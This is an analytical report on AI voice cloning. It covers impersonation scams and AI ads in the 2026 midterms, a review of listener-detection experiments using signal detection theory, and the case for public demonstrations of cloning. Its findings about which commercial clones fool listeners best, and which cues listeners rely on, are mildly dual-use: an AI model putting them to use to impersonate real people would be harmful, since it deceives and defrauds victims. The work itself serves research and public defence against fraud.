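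These cases have more in common with company fraud than with the Slovak recording. The impostor needs to convince only a few people, chosen for their access, and is better off if nobody else hears the message. A voicemail, like the prepared video conference in the Arup case, also spares the impostor from answering questions.

### The 2026 midterms

Before the congressional elections of November 2026, the FBI again warned about cloned voices, but its concern was fraud. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) describes the announcement, which updated one from 2024. Criminals were posing as candidates and campaigns to collect fake donations, sell goods that never arrived or steal personal data. Some offered shares in a "campaign pool" that would supposedly pay out if the candidate won. Victims of these scams may well still vote for the candidate who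 was impersonated. The FBI said the criminals used AI tools to make convincing voices, images and messages, but Markovic doesn't report how many cases there were or estimate how many involved a voice.

AI was far more visible in the campaigns' own advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted $137 million in spending on 220 AI-generated advertisements by 11 October. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, reports that most of the advertisements came from Republicans. Spending had risen from about $80 million in early September but was still little more than 1% of spending on all campaign advertising, which Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, puts at over $10 billion.

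The count is also a poor measure of voice cloning, because it includes any advertisement that the researchers identified as AI-generated. One of the advertisements Solender describes showed a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children. Others fabricated footage of an opponent speaking. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible and saying that God was "non-binary". The words were partly based on things Talarico had said, but the scene was invented. After 20 seconds, the video displayed a notice that AI had generated some of it.

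A robocall like Kramer's fails as soon as the listener recognises it as fake. The Paxton advertisement had a known sponsor, an absurd scene and a label, yet it could still leave voters with an unflattering picture of Talarico. Walker (2026) reports in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that the philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios such advertisements can be effective even when viewers know they are fake. If she is right, teaching people that voices can be copied will not protect them from this kind of persuasion.

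Many cases fall between secret forgery and clearly labelled AI content. A Republican group's advertisements showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia receiving beauty treatments. They did not disclose that AI had produced the scenes, and Georgia did not require them to. In Wisconsin, Representative Derrick Van Orden posted a video in which his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, appeared to say that she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". When Cooke's lawyers demanded that he stop, he replied with an AI-generated duck shouting "cease and desist". Most viewers would probably take the video of Cooke for mockery, but a more plausible false quotation in the same format could mislead them.

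State laws mostly address this by requiring labels. By Solender's count, four states prohibited some uses of deepfakes in political advertisements and 27 more required disclosure, while no federal law specifically regulated them. A label can correct a viewer's belief that a scene is real, provided the viewer sees it. Anyone who stopped watching after 15 seconds missed the Paxton notice. People who want a forgery to pass as real also have no reason to label it.

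### Belief under test

In New Hampshire and Slovakia, investigators could count calls and views, but they had little more than anecdotes about whether people believed the recordings, and no measurement of whether the recordings changed votes. Belief is easier to test, because researchers can play people real and fake speeches and ask which are which. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five such experiments with 2,215 participants.

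In the first experiment, 501 people judged whether 32 speeches by Biden and Donald Trump were real or fake. They knew that half were fake, and each speech appeared in a randomly chosen format. They were right 57% of the time with a transcript, 64% with silent video, 81% with audio and about 86% with video and sound. Guessing would give 50%, so the words alone barely helped. People relied mainly on how the speaker sounded and looked.

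Participants in the first experiment had two unusual advantages, since they learned the correct answer after every speech and knew the proportion of fakes. Groh and colleagues removed both in later experiments and used newer fakes. Participants then recognised 83% of the fake videos voiced by an actor and 72% of those voiced by text-to-speech trained on the presidents' voices. In an experiment with 1,006 people that used only the text-to-speech fakes, hearing a speech instead of reading it improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points on fakes and 4 on real speeches, compared with 24 points overall in the first experiment. The better voices probably explain part of the difference, and the lack of feedback some of the rest.

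That experiment also varied the share of speeches that were fake. Some participants received 4 fakes among 20 speeches and others received 16, without being told how many. Groh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy. This is mildly reassuring about laboratory experiments, which usually contain far more fakes than ordinary life does, but even the lower share in this one was one in five.

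The text-to-speech fakes used software from 2023, and the products of late 2026 are considerably better, so listeners today would probably do worse. The choice of speakers may also have helped the participants. Barrington and colleagues note that most listeners know presidents' voices very well and that political speeches have a characteristic rhythm. A supposedly leaked conversation with a less familiar politician, as in the Slovak case, gives listeners less to compare it with.

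The last experiment, with 200 people, came closest to ordinary listening. Groh and colleagues asked participants what came to mind after each clip, without asking whether it was fake, and checked whether the answers expressed suspicion. Participants voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. For audio alone, the figures were 13.0% and 8.6%. Participants therefore voiced no suspicion about roughly seven in eight of the audio fakes, though some may have had doubts they did not write down. The result still supports the idea that forgers can avoid some suspicion by using audio without video.

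Groh and colleagues also showed every participant in this experiment one very obvious deepfake, a video in which a man's face and glasses visibly change. Some people saw it at the beginning and others at the end. Those who saw it at the beginning were 6.3 points more likely to suspect a real speech of being fake. They were also 7.4 points more likely to suspect a fake one, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Seeing the video first made people more suspicious, but there was no clear sign that it made them better at telling fake speeches from real ones.

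## How well listeners tell a cloned voice from a real one

Seeing an obvious deepfake made participants in a study by Groh and colleagues more suspicious, but there was no clear sign that it made them better at telling fake from real. A single accuracy figure can't separate these two effects. If half the clips in a test are fake, a listener who calls every clip fake and one who calls every clip real both score 50%. On the phone, the first would hang up on her own daughter, and the second would pay a scammer.

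In published studies, listeners' accuracy at identifying synthetic speech ranges from below 40% to about 80%. The quality of the fakes explains part of this range, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers asked listeners and how they scored the answers.

### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure listeners' skill at telling fake clips from real ones separately from their tendency to call clips fake. The theory starts with two proportions. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of fake clips that listeners call fake. The false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of real clips that they call fake, so their accuracy on real clips is $1-F$.

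In the simplest version of the theory, each clip gives the listener an impression of how artificial it sounds. Fake clips sound more artificial on average, but impressions vary, and some real clips sound more artificial than some fakes. The listener sets a threshold and calls a clip fake if it sounds more artificial than that. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how far apart the real and fake clips are on average, and response bias, $c$, measures where the listener has set the threshold:

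$$d' = z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal (bell) curve below which that proportion of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.84)$ is about 1, and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. If $d'$ is 0, listeners call real clips fake as often as they call fake clips fake. For a listener without bias, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy and a $d'$ of 2 to 84%. Listeners with a negative $c$ lean towards answering "fake", and those with a positive $c$ lean towards "real".

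### The same game in 2021 and 2026

The largest experiment on whether people recognise fake speech is an online game open to anyone. Players listen to a clip as many times as they like and judge whether it is real or fake. They then see the answer and the result from a detection program. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) analysed 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players, who heard fakes from 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. They compared the results with those from an earlier version of the game, which Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) ran with 472 players and 13 systems for *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*.

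Players recognised 72.9% of the fake clips in 2021 and 71.2% in 2026. Their accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so the false-alarm rate rose from 27.3% to 35.9%. For 2021 this gives

$$d' = z(0.729)-z(0.273)\approx 0.61+0.60=1.21,\qquad c\approx-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.61-0.60)\approx 0$$

and for 2026

$$d' = z(0.712)-z(0.359)\approx 0.56+0.36=0.92,\qquad c\approx-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.56-0.36)=-0.10$$

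Müller and Choong call the change a "skepticism shift". They conclude that listeners are no worse at hearing the flaws of synthetic speech and have only come to distrust real speech. But the fall in $d'$ means that players also separated the clips less well. With the sensitivity of 2021, players who doubted 35.9% of real clips would have caught about 80% of the fakes instead of 71%. Players did lean more towards "fake" in 2026, though only slightly. (These values come from percentages pooled across all players, so they only approximate the average player's sensitivity.)

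Hit rates also differ greatly between kinds of software, even though the overall rate is nearly constant. The last column of the table combines each hit rate with the overall false-alarm rate for 2026.

| Source of the fake clips | Fakes recognised | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Language models that predict audio tokens | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Older text-to-spectrogram designs, such as Tacotron 2 | 75.4% | 1.05 |
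| Flow matching, a relative of diffusion | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| ASVspoof 5, a research collection of fakes | 85.9% | 1.44 |

The commercial group includes ElevenLabs, whose software produced the Biden robocall. The fakes criminals can most easily buy are therefore also the hardest for listeners to detect.

Players improved a little with practice, from 67.0% correct in their first five rounds to 71.0% after the fifteenth, and stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Some of this gain may have come from weaker players quitting, since only 136 people were left by round 50. In 2021, Müller and colleagues avoided much of this problem by following only people who had played at least 20 rounds, and saw their accuracy rise from 67% to 80%. Other researchers sometimes quote the 80% from that experiment, but it is the accuracy of practised players. In both years players learned the right answer after every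 clip, which is rarely possible with telephone calls.

The detection program that ran alongside the 2026 game was right 94.5% of the time, against 68.7% for the players. It did worst on clips made by token-predicting language models (83.7%) and diffusion models (84.7%), which contradicts the abstract's claim that it scored above 94.5% in all conditions. Müller and Choong describe the program's performance as stable since 2021, when they put it at 95.5%. But in 2021, Müller and colleagues explained that a detector could reach about 95% on their clips by a shortcut, because silence in a recording showed that it was real. When they removed the silences at the beginning and end, a better-designed detector did only about as well as the players.

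### Have listeners become more sceptical?

If the public has come to distrust real speech, publicity about voice cloning may be one cause. Comparing the two games can't establish this, because they differed in much more than the year.

In 2021 the real clips all came from ASVspoof 2019, a research collection of short recorded sentences. In 2026 they came from three sources: LJSpeech, a recording of one woman reading from books; In-The-Wild, a collection of public recordings of celebrities and politicians; and ASVspoof 5, a collection of crowdsourced speech. A noisy or heavily compressed recording may sound less real than a clean one, whatever the listener thinks about deepfakes. Müller and Choong don't report separate results for the three sources, but their published data include each clip's source, so other researchers can check for differences.

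The fakes changed too, and better fakes can make people doubt real speech even if their attitudes stay the same. The best evidence comes from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 50 British listeners heard 40 recordings of real people mixed with 40 AI voices that ElevenLabs' software had generated without copying anyone. They called 81% of the real recordings human. Another 50 listeners heard the same recordings mixed with clones of the same speakers, and called only 62% of the real recordings human. The researchers ran both experiments on the same day in October 2024, so a change in public opinion can't explain the gap, which is more than twice the 8.6-point fall in the game.

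Lavan and colleagues suggest that convincing clones made the listeners doubt their own judgments. In a third experiment, 50 other people heard the real recordings, the clones and the invented voices together, and called 72% of the real recordings human. Players of the 2026 game likewise heard much better fakes than players in 2021, and they learned from the feedback that smooth, natural speech could be fake. This could explain the whole "skepticism shift", though attitudes may also have changed.

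Other features of the game support the same conclusion. It was meant to present a real clip half the time, but about 65% of the pooled judgements must have concerned fakes, because players were right about 64.1% of real clips, 71.2% of fakes and 68.7% of clips overall. The breakdown by type of system implies the same share. Players who learned from the feedback that fakes were more common had good reason to answer "fake" more often. The two accuracy figures for 2021 are too close together to show whether that game had the same imbalance.

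The game also played fakes from a system less often if players had done well on that system. A system they caught 60% of the time came up about five times as often as one they caught 95% of the time. This keeps the hit rate down when many fakes are easy to catch, so the similar hit rates in 2021 and 2026 are weak evidence that the ability to hear fakes has stayed the same. A smaller difference is that the 2021 analysis left out anyone who had played fewer than ten rounds, while the 2026 analysis left out only those who had played fewer than five, so it included less practised players.

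The players had also chosen to take part in a game about deepfakes, and the researchers didn't ask them in either year how much they knew about voice cloning or how far they trusted recordings. Because the game was anonymous, nobody knows how many people played both versions. Researchers would have to play the 2021 clips to a comparable group today to separate a change in the public from a change in the clips.

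Müller is affiliated with the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and with Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and deepfake detection. The experiment found that commercial voices are the hardest for people to recognise as fake, and that software detects fakes better than people do. The affiliation with Resemble doesn't make these results wrong, but it is another reason for others to repeat the analysis, which they can do because the listeners' judgements are public.

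### Real speech or a perfect copy?

Lavan and colleagues also report one of the most pessimistic results on clones. Listeners called 58% of the clones human, against 62% of the real recordings in the same experiment. Sensitivity was 0.10, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. It was 1.30 for the invented voices. When the researchers mixed all three kinds of voice, sensitivity to the clones was 0.13, just enough to be statistically significant.

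A skilled forger would need little to match these clones, which the researchers made with ElevenLabs' instant cloning from about four minutes of speech per person. They removed breaths, background noise and silences from both real and cloned clips, and played a single sentence from each speaker. This made the comparison fair but also removed cues that help people recognise a human, so listeners might do better with longer, messier recordings.

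The word "hyperrealistic" in the paper's title refers to people judging AI-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of actual people. Overall, listeners did not judge voice clones to be real more often than real voices, although some individual clones sounded more real than the person they copied. Listeners rated the clones as somewhat more dominant than the real voices and about as trustworthy, and neither rating would hinder someone impersonating a chief executive.

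An impostor's voice has to sound both human and like the right person. Barrington and colleagues tested these separately. They recorded 220 Americans and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs from the speaker's first two recordings. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be artificial. Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes the two groups as the same listeners, but they were different people.

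The often-quoted figure of 80% comes from asking listeners whether two clips were of the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener said "same person" 83% of the time. The median was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for real clips of two similar-sounding people. Listeners could therefore usually tell similar voices apart, and the clones were very good but not perfect likenesses.

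Listeners correctly judged 67.4% of the real clips to be real and 60.8% of the clones to be fake. This corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.73 and a $c$ of about +0.09, a slight bias towards "real". Their sensitivity was close to that of the 2026 players with commercial fakes and well above what Lavan and colleagues found, probably in part because these recordings kept their breaths, clicks and hesitations.

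Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7% for clips of someone reading aloud and 76.7% for spontaneous answers. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest that people who doubt a caller keep the conversation going and ask open-ended questions. This sounds sensible, but the listeners only heard recordings and never talked to a clone. The follow-up was also too small to separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length.

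Many listeners said they had listened for background noise, but the amount of noise had no measurable effect on their accuracy. Many also mentioned breathing, especially the worst performers, while the best performers more often mentioned the pace of speech. Every listener correctly identified the same six recordings, all of which were real. Most of these contained spontaneous speech, with mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah". Such sounds can apparently reassure listeners that a real voice is real, but current software can produce them too.

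Barrington's co-author Hany Farid co-founded a company that develops detection methods, and ElevenLabs gave the researchers access to its cloning service. The claim that people need better technology suits a detection company, but the results would not help ElevenLabs present its product as harmless.

More recent clones do not always pass as the person they copy. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who compared recordings of 100 public figures with other recordings, clones and blends of two voices. The clones came from Sonic 3, a commercial model from Cartesia. When listeners compared a clone with a real recording of the same speaker, they said "different person" 41% of the time.

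Listeners also answered "different person" 31% of the time when they heard two genuine clips of the same celebrity from different recordings, so cloning added only about ten points. People sound different from one interview to the next, and listeners who don't know them well tend to hear two speakers. Barrington's speakers recorded all their clips for one project with the same web application, which probably made them easier to recognise.

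### Scam scripts, distraction and trust

In most of these experiments, people listened to harmless sentences and had no other task. Three experiments from 2026 each added something found in a real call or social media feed.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had 22 listeners classify 16 clips of the openings of scam calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize. Two American men and two AI voices read the same scripts, once calmly and once urgently. The researchers wrote pauses and filler words into the scripts, so the AI voices hesitated too.

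Listeners gave the right answer 37.5% of the time, which the researchers describe as worse than chance. But listeners could also answer "unsure", and the researchers counted this as wrong. If about a quarter of the answers were "unsure", the rest were right half the time, the same as guessing. Listeners' sensitivity to the difference between AI and human voices is more informative, and it was about zero. Most of the AI clips, and most of the human ones, received more votes for the wrong label than for the right one.

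The reasons listeners gave help explain their mistakes. Many took stumbles and filler words as proof of a human speaker, although the AI voices had them too. Others distrusted voices that were very smooth or clear, or thought a call was artificial because banks often use automated systems. Listeners' confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy, as several of the clips that fooled most people also drew many "very confident" answers.

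The experiment used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the result may depend heavily on those four voices. The AI voices were also ordinary commercial ones, not clones, so the result applies more to calls from a supposed bank clerk than to calls from a supposed relative. The experiment mainly shows that a familiar scam script doesn't help listeners tell the AI voices from the human ones. They might still have recognised the story and not fallen for the scam.

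People on the phone may be distracted by cooking, driving or panic. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) tested how a second task affected 30 young adults' ability to detect cloned voices. They used a free program, TorToise, to clone the voices of four well-known British and American newsreaders from at least an hour of speech each. Participants judged some clips with full attention and others while watching digits change on a screen and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

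Accuracy was 68% when listeners gave the voices their full attention and 66% when they also watched digits for a 3 after a 1, a difference well within chance. When the same people then heard the newsreaders over news footage that did not show the speaker, accuracy rose to 75%. The footage may have helped them concentrate, but everyone saw it last, after judging 48 other clips, so practice could explain some of the gain. The experiment contradicts the idea that any distraction makes people easier to fool. It is weak evidence about how a frightened parent would do, because the digit task was light, and six participants even found the voices easier to judge while doing it.

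The percentages from these experiments are easier to compare when converted into sensitivity and bias. The figures for Gohsen's experiment cover both audio conditions, with and without the digits.

| Experiment | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Approximate d′ | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
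| Barrington and colleagues | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 | +0.09 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 42% | 38% | 0.10 | +0.25 |
| Gohsen and colleagues, audio only | 63% | 30% | 0.86 | +0.10 |

Only the players of the 2026 game leaned towards "fake". The other recent listeners leaned towards "real", even though they knew some voices were artificial. If distrust of recorded speech had become general, it would probably have appeared in these groups too. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different clips and instructions, but it provides no evidence of a broad shift in attitudes.

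Context can also lead listeners to trust a recording. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 Americans to act as moderators for an imaginary social network and mark any parts of 20 clips that sounded artificial. Five clips were real, five were entirely synthetic, and ten were real speech with synthetic passages. Some participants read that a hostile group was targeting the network, and others read that they were evaluating a promising technology. Participants saw pleasant or unpleasant pictures before the clips. About half of the clips, chosen at random regardless of whether they were real, carried a label saying that they came from a verified source.

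None of these cues had a clear overall effect on accuracy. The study had so few participants that it could have missed moderate effects, especially from the introductory story, which divided them into two small groups. Erscoi and Kinnunen also point out that everyone was already looking for fakes, which would have weakened the effect of a reassuring label. Participants spent about half a minute less on clips with the label, which suggests that it did influence how they listened. A false "verified" label might well have more effect on someone with no reason to be suspicious.

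Participants marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech, but this figure understates how well they detected it. The researchers divided each clip into slices of a fifth of a second and counted every unmarked slice as a judgement of "real". Someone who showed distrust of a synthetic clip by marking one odd word was therefore scored as wrong about the rest. The group classified all five synthetic clips as partly synthetic. Participants also rated the synthetic clips as more mechanical and less expressive than the real ones, so they had noticed something even where they marked nothing.

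### A voice the listener knows

A fraudster who imitates a daughter has to convince someone who has heard her speak for decades. Few experiments have cloned a voice that the listeners knew personally, and the best-known result is easy to misread. For *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021) cloned the voice of a professor at their university from about three hours of recordings. Participants in an online survey heard ten real clips of him and eleven fakes, including one asking for an A+ to be entered as a grade. On average, they detected 37% of the fakes. Gohsen and colleagues later cited this figure as the result for participants who knew the professor's voice.

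About half of the 102 participants were in a mixed group, and two thirds of that group did not know the professor's voice. The group detected 27% of the fakes. The 19 students who knew him only from online lectures detected 55%, and the 14 who knew him in person detected 63%. But 17 of his colleagues and other faculty members, who presumably knew him too, also detected only 27%.

Familiarity may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The students were younger than the faculty, worked with computers, and may have been more eager to do well. The researchers suspect that some participants ignored the instruction to listen to each clip only once. With groups this small, a few attentive students could make a large difference.

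The 37% score does not mean that people did worse than a coin toss, because the researchers gave half credit for "rather fake" and left out answers of "no idea". Someone who answered "rather fake" to all eleven fakes would have been right every time but scored only 50%. The researchers also added noise, echo and other effects to the real clips so that a clean studio sound would not give them away. This made the test more like a telephone call, but may have made the real professor sound artificial.

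Familiarity with a speaker should help somewhat. Tang and Groh summarise earlier research in which listeners who knew a speaker were less likely to mistake two of that person's recordings for two different people. Those listeners draw on long-term memory of how the voice varies, while listeners who don't know the speaker can only compare the clips they hear. Most of Tang and Groh's own data concern unfamiliar voices, because listeners failed to name the celebrity in 78% of the trials.

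*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* reports an experiment on friends that compared clones of a participant's own voice, a friend's voice and a stranger's. Discussing this line of work, Lavan and colleagues say that strangers may rate clones more favourably than real recordings, but people who know the voice do so only if the clone resembles it closely. Friends therefore seem to notice a poor likeness that strangers accept. These findings don't show whether friends would notice it in an unexpected call.

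Familiarity with a voice may also make people easier to deceive. Someone who knows a voice well can recognise it from a few words, and may then stop listening critically. The British chief executive in the 2019 fraud recognised his boss's accent and melody because he knew the man. None of these experiments tests whether quick recognition has this effect.

### Expecting a fake

Almost everyone tested on telling real voices from fake ones knew that some were fake. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 listeners were right about 73% of the time, but half of the clips were fake and the listeners knew what to listen for. *Warning* contrasts this with ordinary life, where most voices are real and few people listen for flaws.

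Listeners who expect fakes may pay closer attention to the sound, which may help them tell cloned voices from real ones. They can also become more willing to call any voice fake, so that they catch more fakes but misjudge more real voices. An experiment by Malinka and others, cited in a survey by Sun and colleagues, found that prior information affects recognition. The effect of warnings and training depends on which of these changes they produce.

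The threshold alone can greatly change how many fakes a listener catches. Suppose she has the sensitivity of the 2026 players, a $d'$ of 0.92. If she is unsuspicious and doubts only one real voice in 20, the formula gives a hit rate of about 23%. To catch nine fakes in ten, she would have to doubt about 64% of the real voices she hears. An experiment in which people expect fakes therefore overstates both how many they would catch in an ordinary week and how often they would doubt a real caller.

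The base rate, or the share of calls that are fake, limits how useful a listener's suspicion can be. If one call in 1,000 used a cloned voice, a listener with the hit and false-alarm rates of the 2026 players would catch 712 of the 1,000 fakes in a million calls, but she would also doubt about 359,000 of the 999,000 real calls. Only about one in 500 of the calls she doubted would be fake, which is twice the rate among all calls. A demand for cash or secrecy should change her estimate far more than the sound of the voice does.

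People may also notice an odd voice and carry on. For *Hello, It's Me* (2021), researchers interviewed participants live using a synthetic voice, which they passed off as a sick interviewer's. The voice was not very good, but the excuse dispelled many doubts. One participant said afterwards that "the voice did seem pretty weird, but since I trust you both" they had gone along with it. Others had felt it would be rude to comment on someone's voice. Participants in the four interviews without the excuse expressed more scepticism when questioned afterwards.

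## The argument for demonstrating voice cloning in public

When the start-up Lyrebird presented its voice cloning in 2017, it put an ethics statement on its website warning that the technology could mislead diplomats, help people commit fraud and weaken recordings as evidence in court. It proposed to deal with these dangers by making the technology available to anyone. "We hope that everyone will soon be aware that such technology exists," the company wrote in the statement, which Crowe (2017) reprinted in *Lyrebird AI Learns to Copy Voices in 1 Minute*.

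Since then a film director, a senator, several journalists and OpenAI have presented fakes in public for much the same reason, mostly without releasing a tool. Their argument has five premises:

1. Voice cloning will spread whatever any one developer does.
2. People trust voices too much because they do not know that software can copy them.
3. Hearing a convincing copy corrects this better than a description does.
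4. People and institutions that know about cloning are harder to deceive.
5. This benefit outweighs the help that the demonstration gives to deceivers.

Few demonstrators state all five, and evidence for one premise may have no bearing on the next.

### What each premise needs

Voice cloning has spread, as predicted. Free models now run on home computers, and Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025) found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. José Sotelo, one of Lyrebird's founders, had said of technology that "it's not possible to stop it", according to ETF Trends. But the argument assumes that cloning would have spread without the demonstrator, which requires evidence that other developers were close behind. In 2017 they probably were, since Adobe and DeepMind had both presented new speech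 software in 2016.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) advise researchers to ignore the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory releases its work because it expects the others to, that expectation becomes self-fulfilling.

The premise that people trust voices out of ignorance is harder to establish. A survey can measure how many people have heard of cloning, but the premise requires evidence that people who know about it trust a copied voice less than similar people who don't. Recognising a voice may instead disarm people whatever they know, as a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion argues in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026). Deborah Del Mastro, the mother who paid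 $5,400 to a supposed drug cartel, told a US Senate panel in July 2026, "It was her voice. It was absolutely her voice" (*AI Scams Threaten Seniors*, IANS, 2026). In the investment game run by Schanke and colleagues, telling people that their partner was an AI did not measurably reduce their trust in a voice like their own. Ignorance therefore seems to explain trust in a news recording, which listeners can think over, better than trust in a sobbing relative on the phone.

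Researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear a cloned voice or read about one, then test them later on real and fake voices, to show that hearing one works better. People who demonstrate voice cloning have mostly reported how listeners felt. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl reports that the actor James Nesbitt said he was "horrified" by a clone of his own voice. The audio-editing company Descript, which took over Lyrebird, describes people's first experience of its cloning feature as *wunderschrecken*, a mixture of wonder and dread. Strong feelings may help people remember the lesson, but they may also make people suspicious of every voice.

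Knowing that voices can be copied helps people only if they remember it at the right moment. Lyrebird's co-founder Alexandre de Brébisson compared cloning to Photoshop, which made people aware that photographs can be faked. But he conceded to The Verge that people still fall for convincing pictures in the right context. Timo Baumann, the speech researcher who criticised Lyrebird's sound quality, told Scientific American that tampering could probably still be detected, "but I'm not saying that everybody will check." Evidence that people do remember would be a change in their behaviour, such as hanging up and calling back, or in an institution's procedures.

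The last premise is a matter of quantities. Suppose a demonstration raises the number of attempted frauds by a proportion $a$, because it gives criminals a tool or an idea. It reaches a share $s$ of potential victims and cuts the criminals' chance of success with those people by a proportion $r$. If criminals choose victims without regard to who has seen the demonstration, the number of successful frauds falls only when

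$$(1+a)(1-sr)<1,\qquad\text{that is, when } sr>\frac{a}{1+a}$$

In April 2018, the media company BuzzFeed released a fake video of Barack Obama as a warning. It had more than 4.8 million views by September, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018). Even if each view came from a different American, the video reached only about 1.5% of the population. If it halved those people's risk, $sr$ would be about 0.7%, and a rise in attempts of about the same size would cancel the benefit. The video probably caused no such rise, because it gave forgers nothing to use. Releasing a tool could easily cause a larger rise. The formula also leaves out the harm done when people doubt real calls.

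### From fake presidents to a fake senator

Lyrebird's clips of Trump, Obama and Clinton still sounded robotic. Listeners learned that good copies were coming, but they did not hear one.

Michael Mazzella, writing in the Georgetown Law Technology Review in October 2017, agreed that misuse was inevitable but was much less hopeful about the result. He expected cloning to improve faster than methods of authenticating audio, which would leave courts vulnerable to fabricated evidence. If he was right, knowing that recordings can be faked would not by itself help jurors much, because they would still have to decide whether a particular recording was fake.

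Lyrebird did not keep to its plan for open access. By 2019 it required users to speak particular phrases instead of uploading any recording they liked, as Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) note in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*. After the merger, Descript told customers they could use the cloning feature, Overdub, only on their own voice. Descript still requires spoken proof of consent, according to its current ethics statement.

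BuzzFeed and the actor and director Jordan Peele made the Obama video. It appeared to show Obama insulting Trump, and then a split screen revealed Peele speaking the words. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive and Peele's brother-in-law, told Fox News that the idea came from a conversation about the need to warn the public. Its advice to viewers was to be more careful about what they trust online and to rely on trusted news sources. Viewers can use that advice when they see a political clip, but it doesn't help someone who has just answered a call from a cloned voice.

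Viewers also learned nothing about voice cloning from the video, because Peele imitated Obama's voice himself and software altered only the picture. Production took 56 hours and a video effects professional, according to The New Daily (2018), so viewers who read about it could reasonably have concluded that an ordinary criminal could not make such fakes.

On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut opened a hearing on AI, at which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was a witness, by playing a statement in a clone of his own voice. The statement, reproduced in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, deplored "the unbridled exploitation of personal data". Blumenthal then revealed that ChatGPT had written the words and that software had produced the voice. He asked what would have happened if the statement had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership, according to Fox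 Business' *Senator kicks off AI hearing with deepfaked opening statement*.

Two months later, in *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Blumenthal said the recording had "mesmerized and deeply frightened a lot of people". He added that the science-fiction image of a machine out of control was what really held people's attention. Some may therefore have come away more afraid of AI in general but no more careful about phone calls. But Blumenthal's immediate purpose was legislation, and a general fear may have helped with that.

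OpenAI demonstrated its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, without releasing it widely. It began showing the model to policymakers "at the highest levels" in the summer of 2023. In March 2024 it published sample recordings but gave only a few partners access. OpenAI wrote in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that people should understand where the technology is headed "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not". It hoped the preview would encourage banks to phase out voice login, and it called for public education, policies to protect people's voices and better ways to trace the origin of recordings.

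The partners had to obtain each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not let individual users create their own voices, and OpenAI watermarked the audio to make it traceable. The company had originally planned to admit up to 100 developers, but stopped at about ten after feedback from policymakers, educators and others, according to The Japan Times (2024). If the private briefings contributed to this feedback, their first effect was to change OpenAI's own plans.

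### Four ways to demonstrate a clone

| Demonstration | What the audience learns | What a deceiver gains |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the tool | How easily anyone can copy a voice | A working tool |
| Playing a clone without releasing the tool | That a good copy is possible | The idea, and some evidence that it works |
| Testing one institution | That a particular check can fail, and under what conditions | A target and part of a method |
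| Letting people hear their own clone | That their own voice can be copied | Little, if only the speaker can make the clone |

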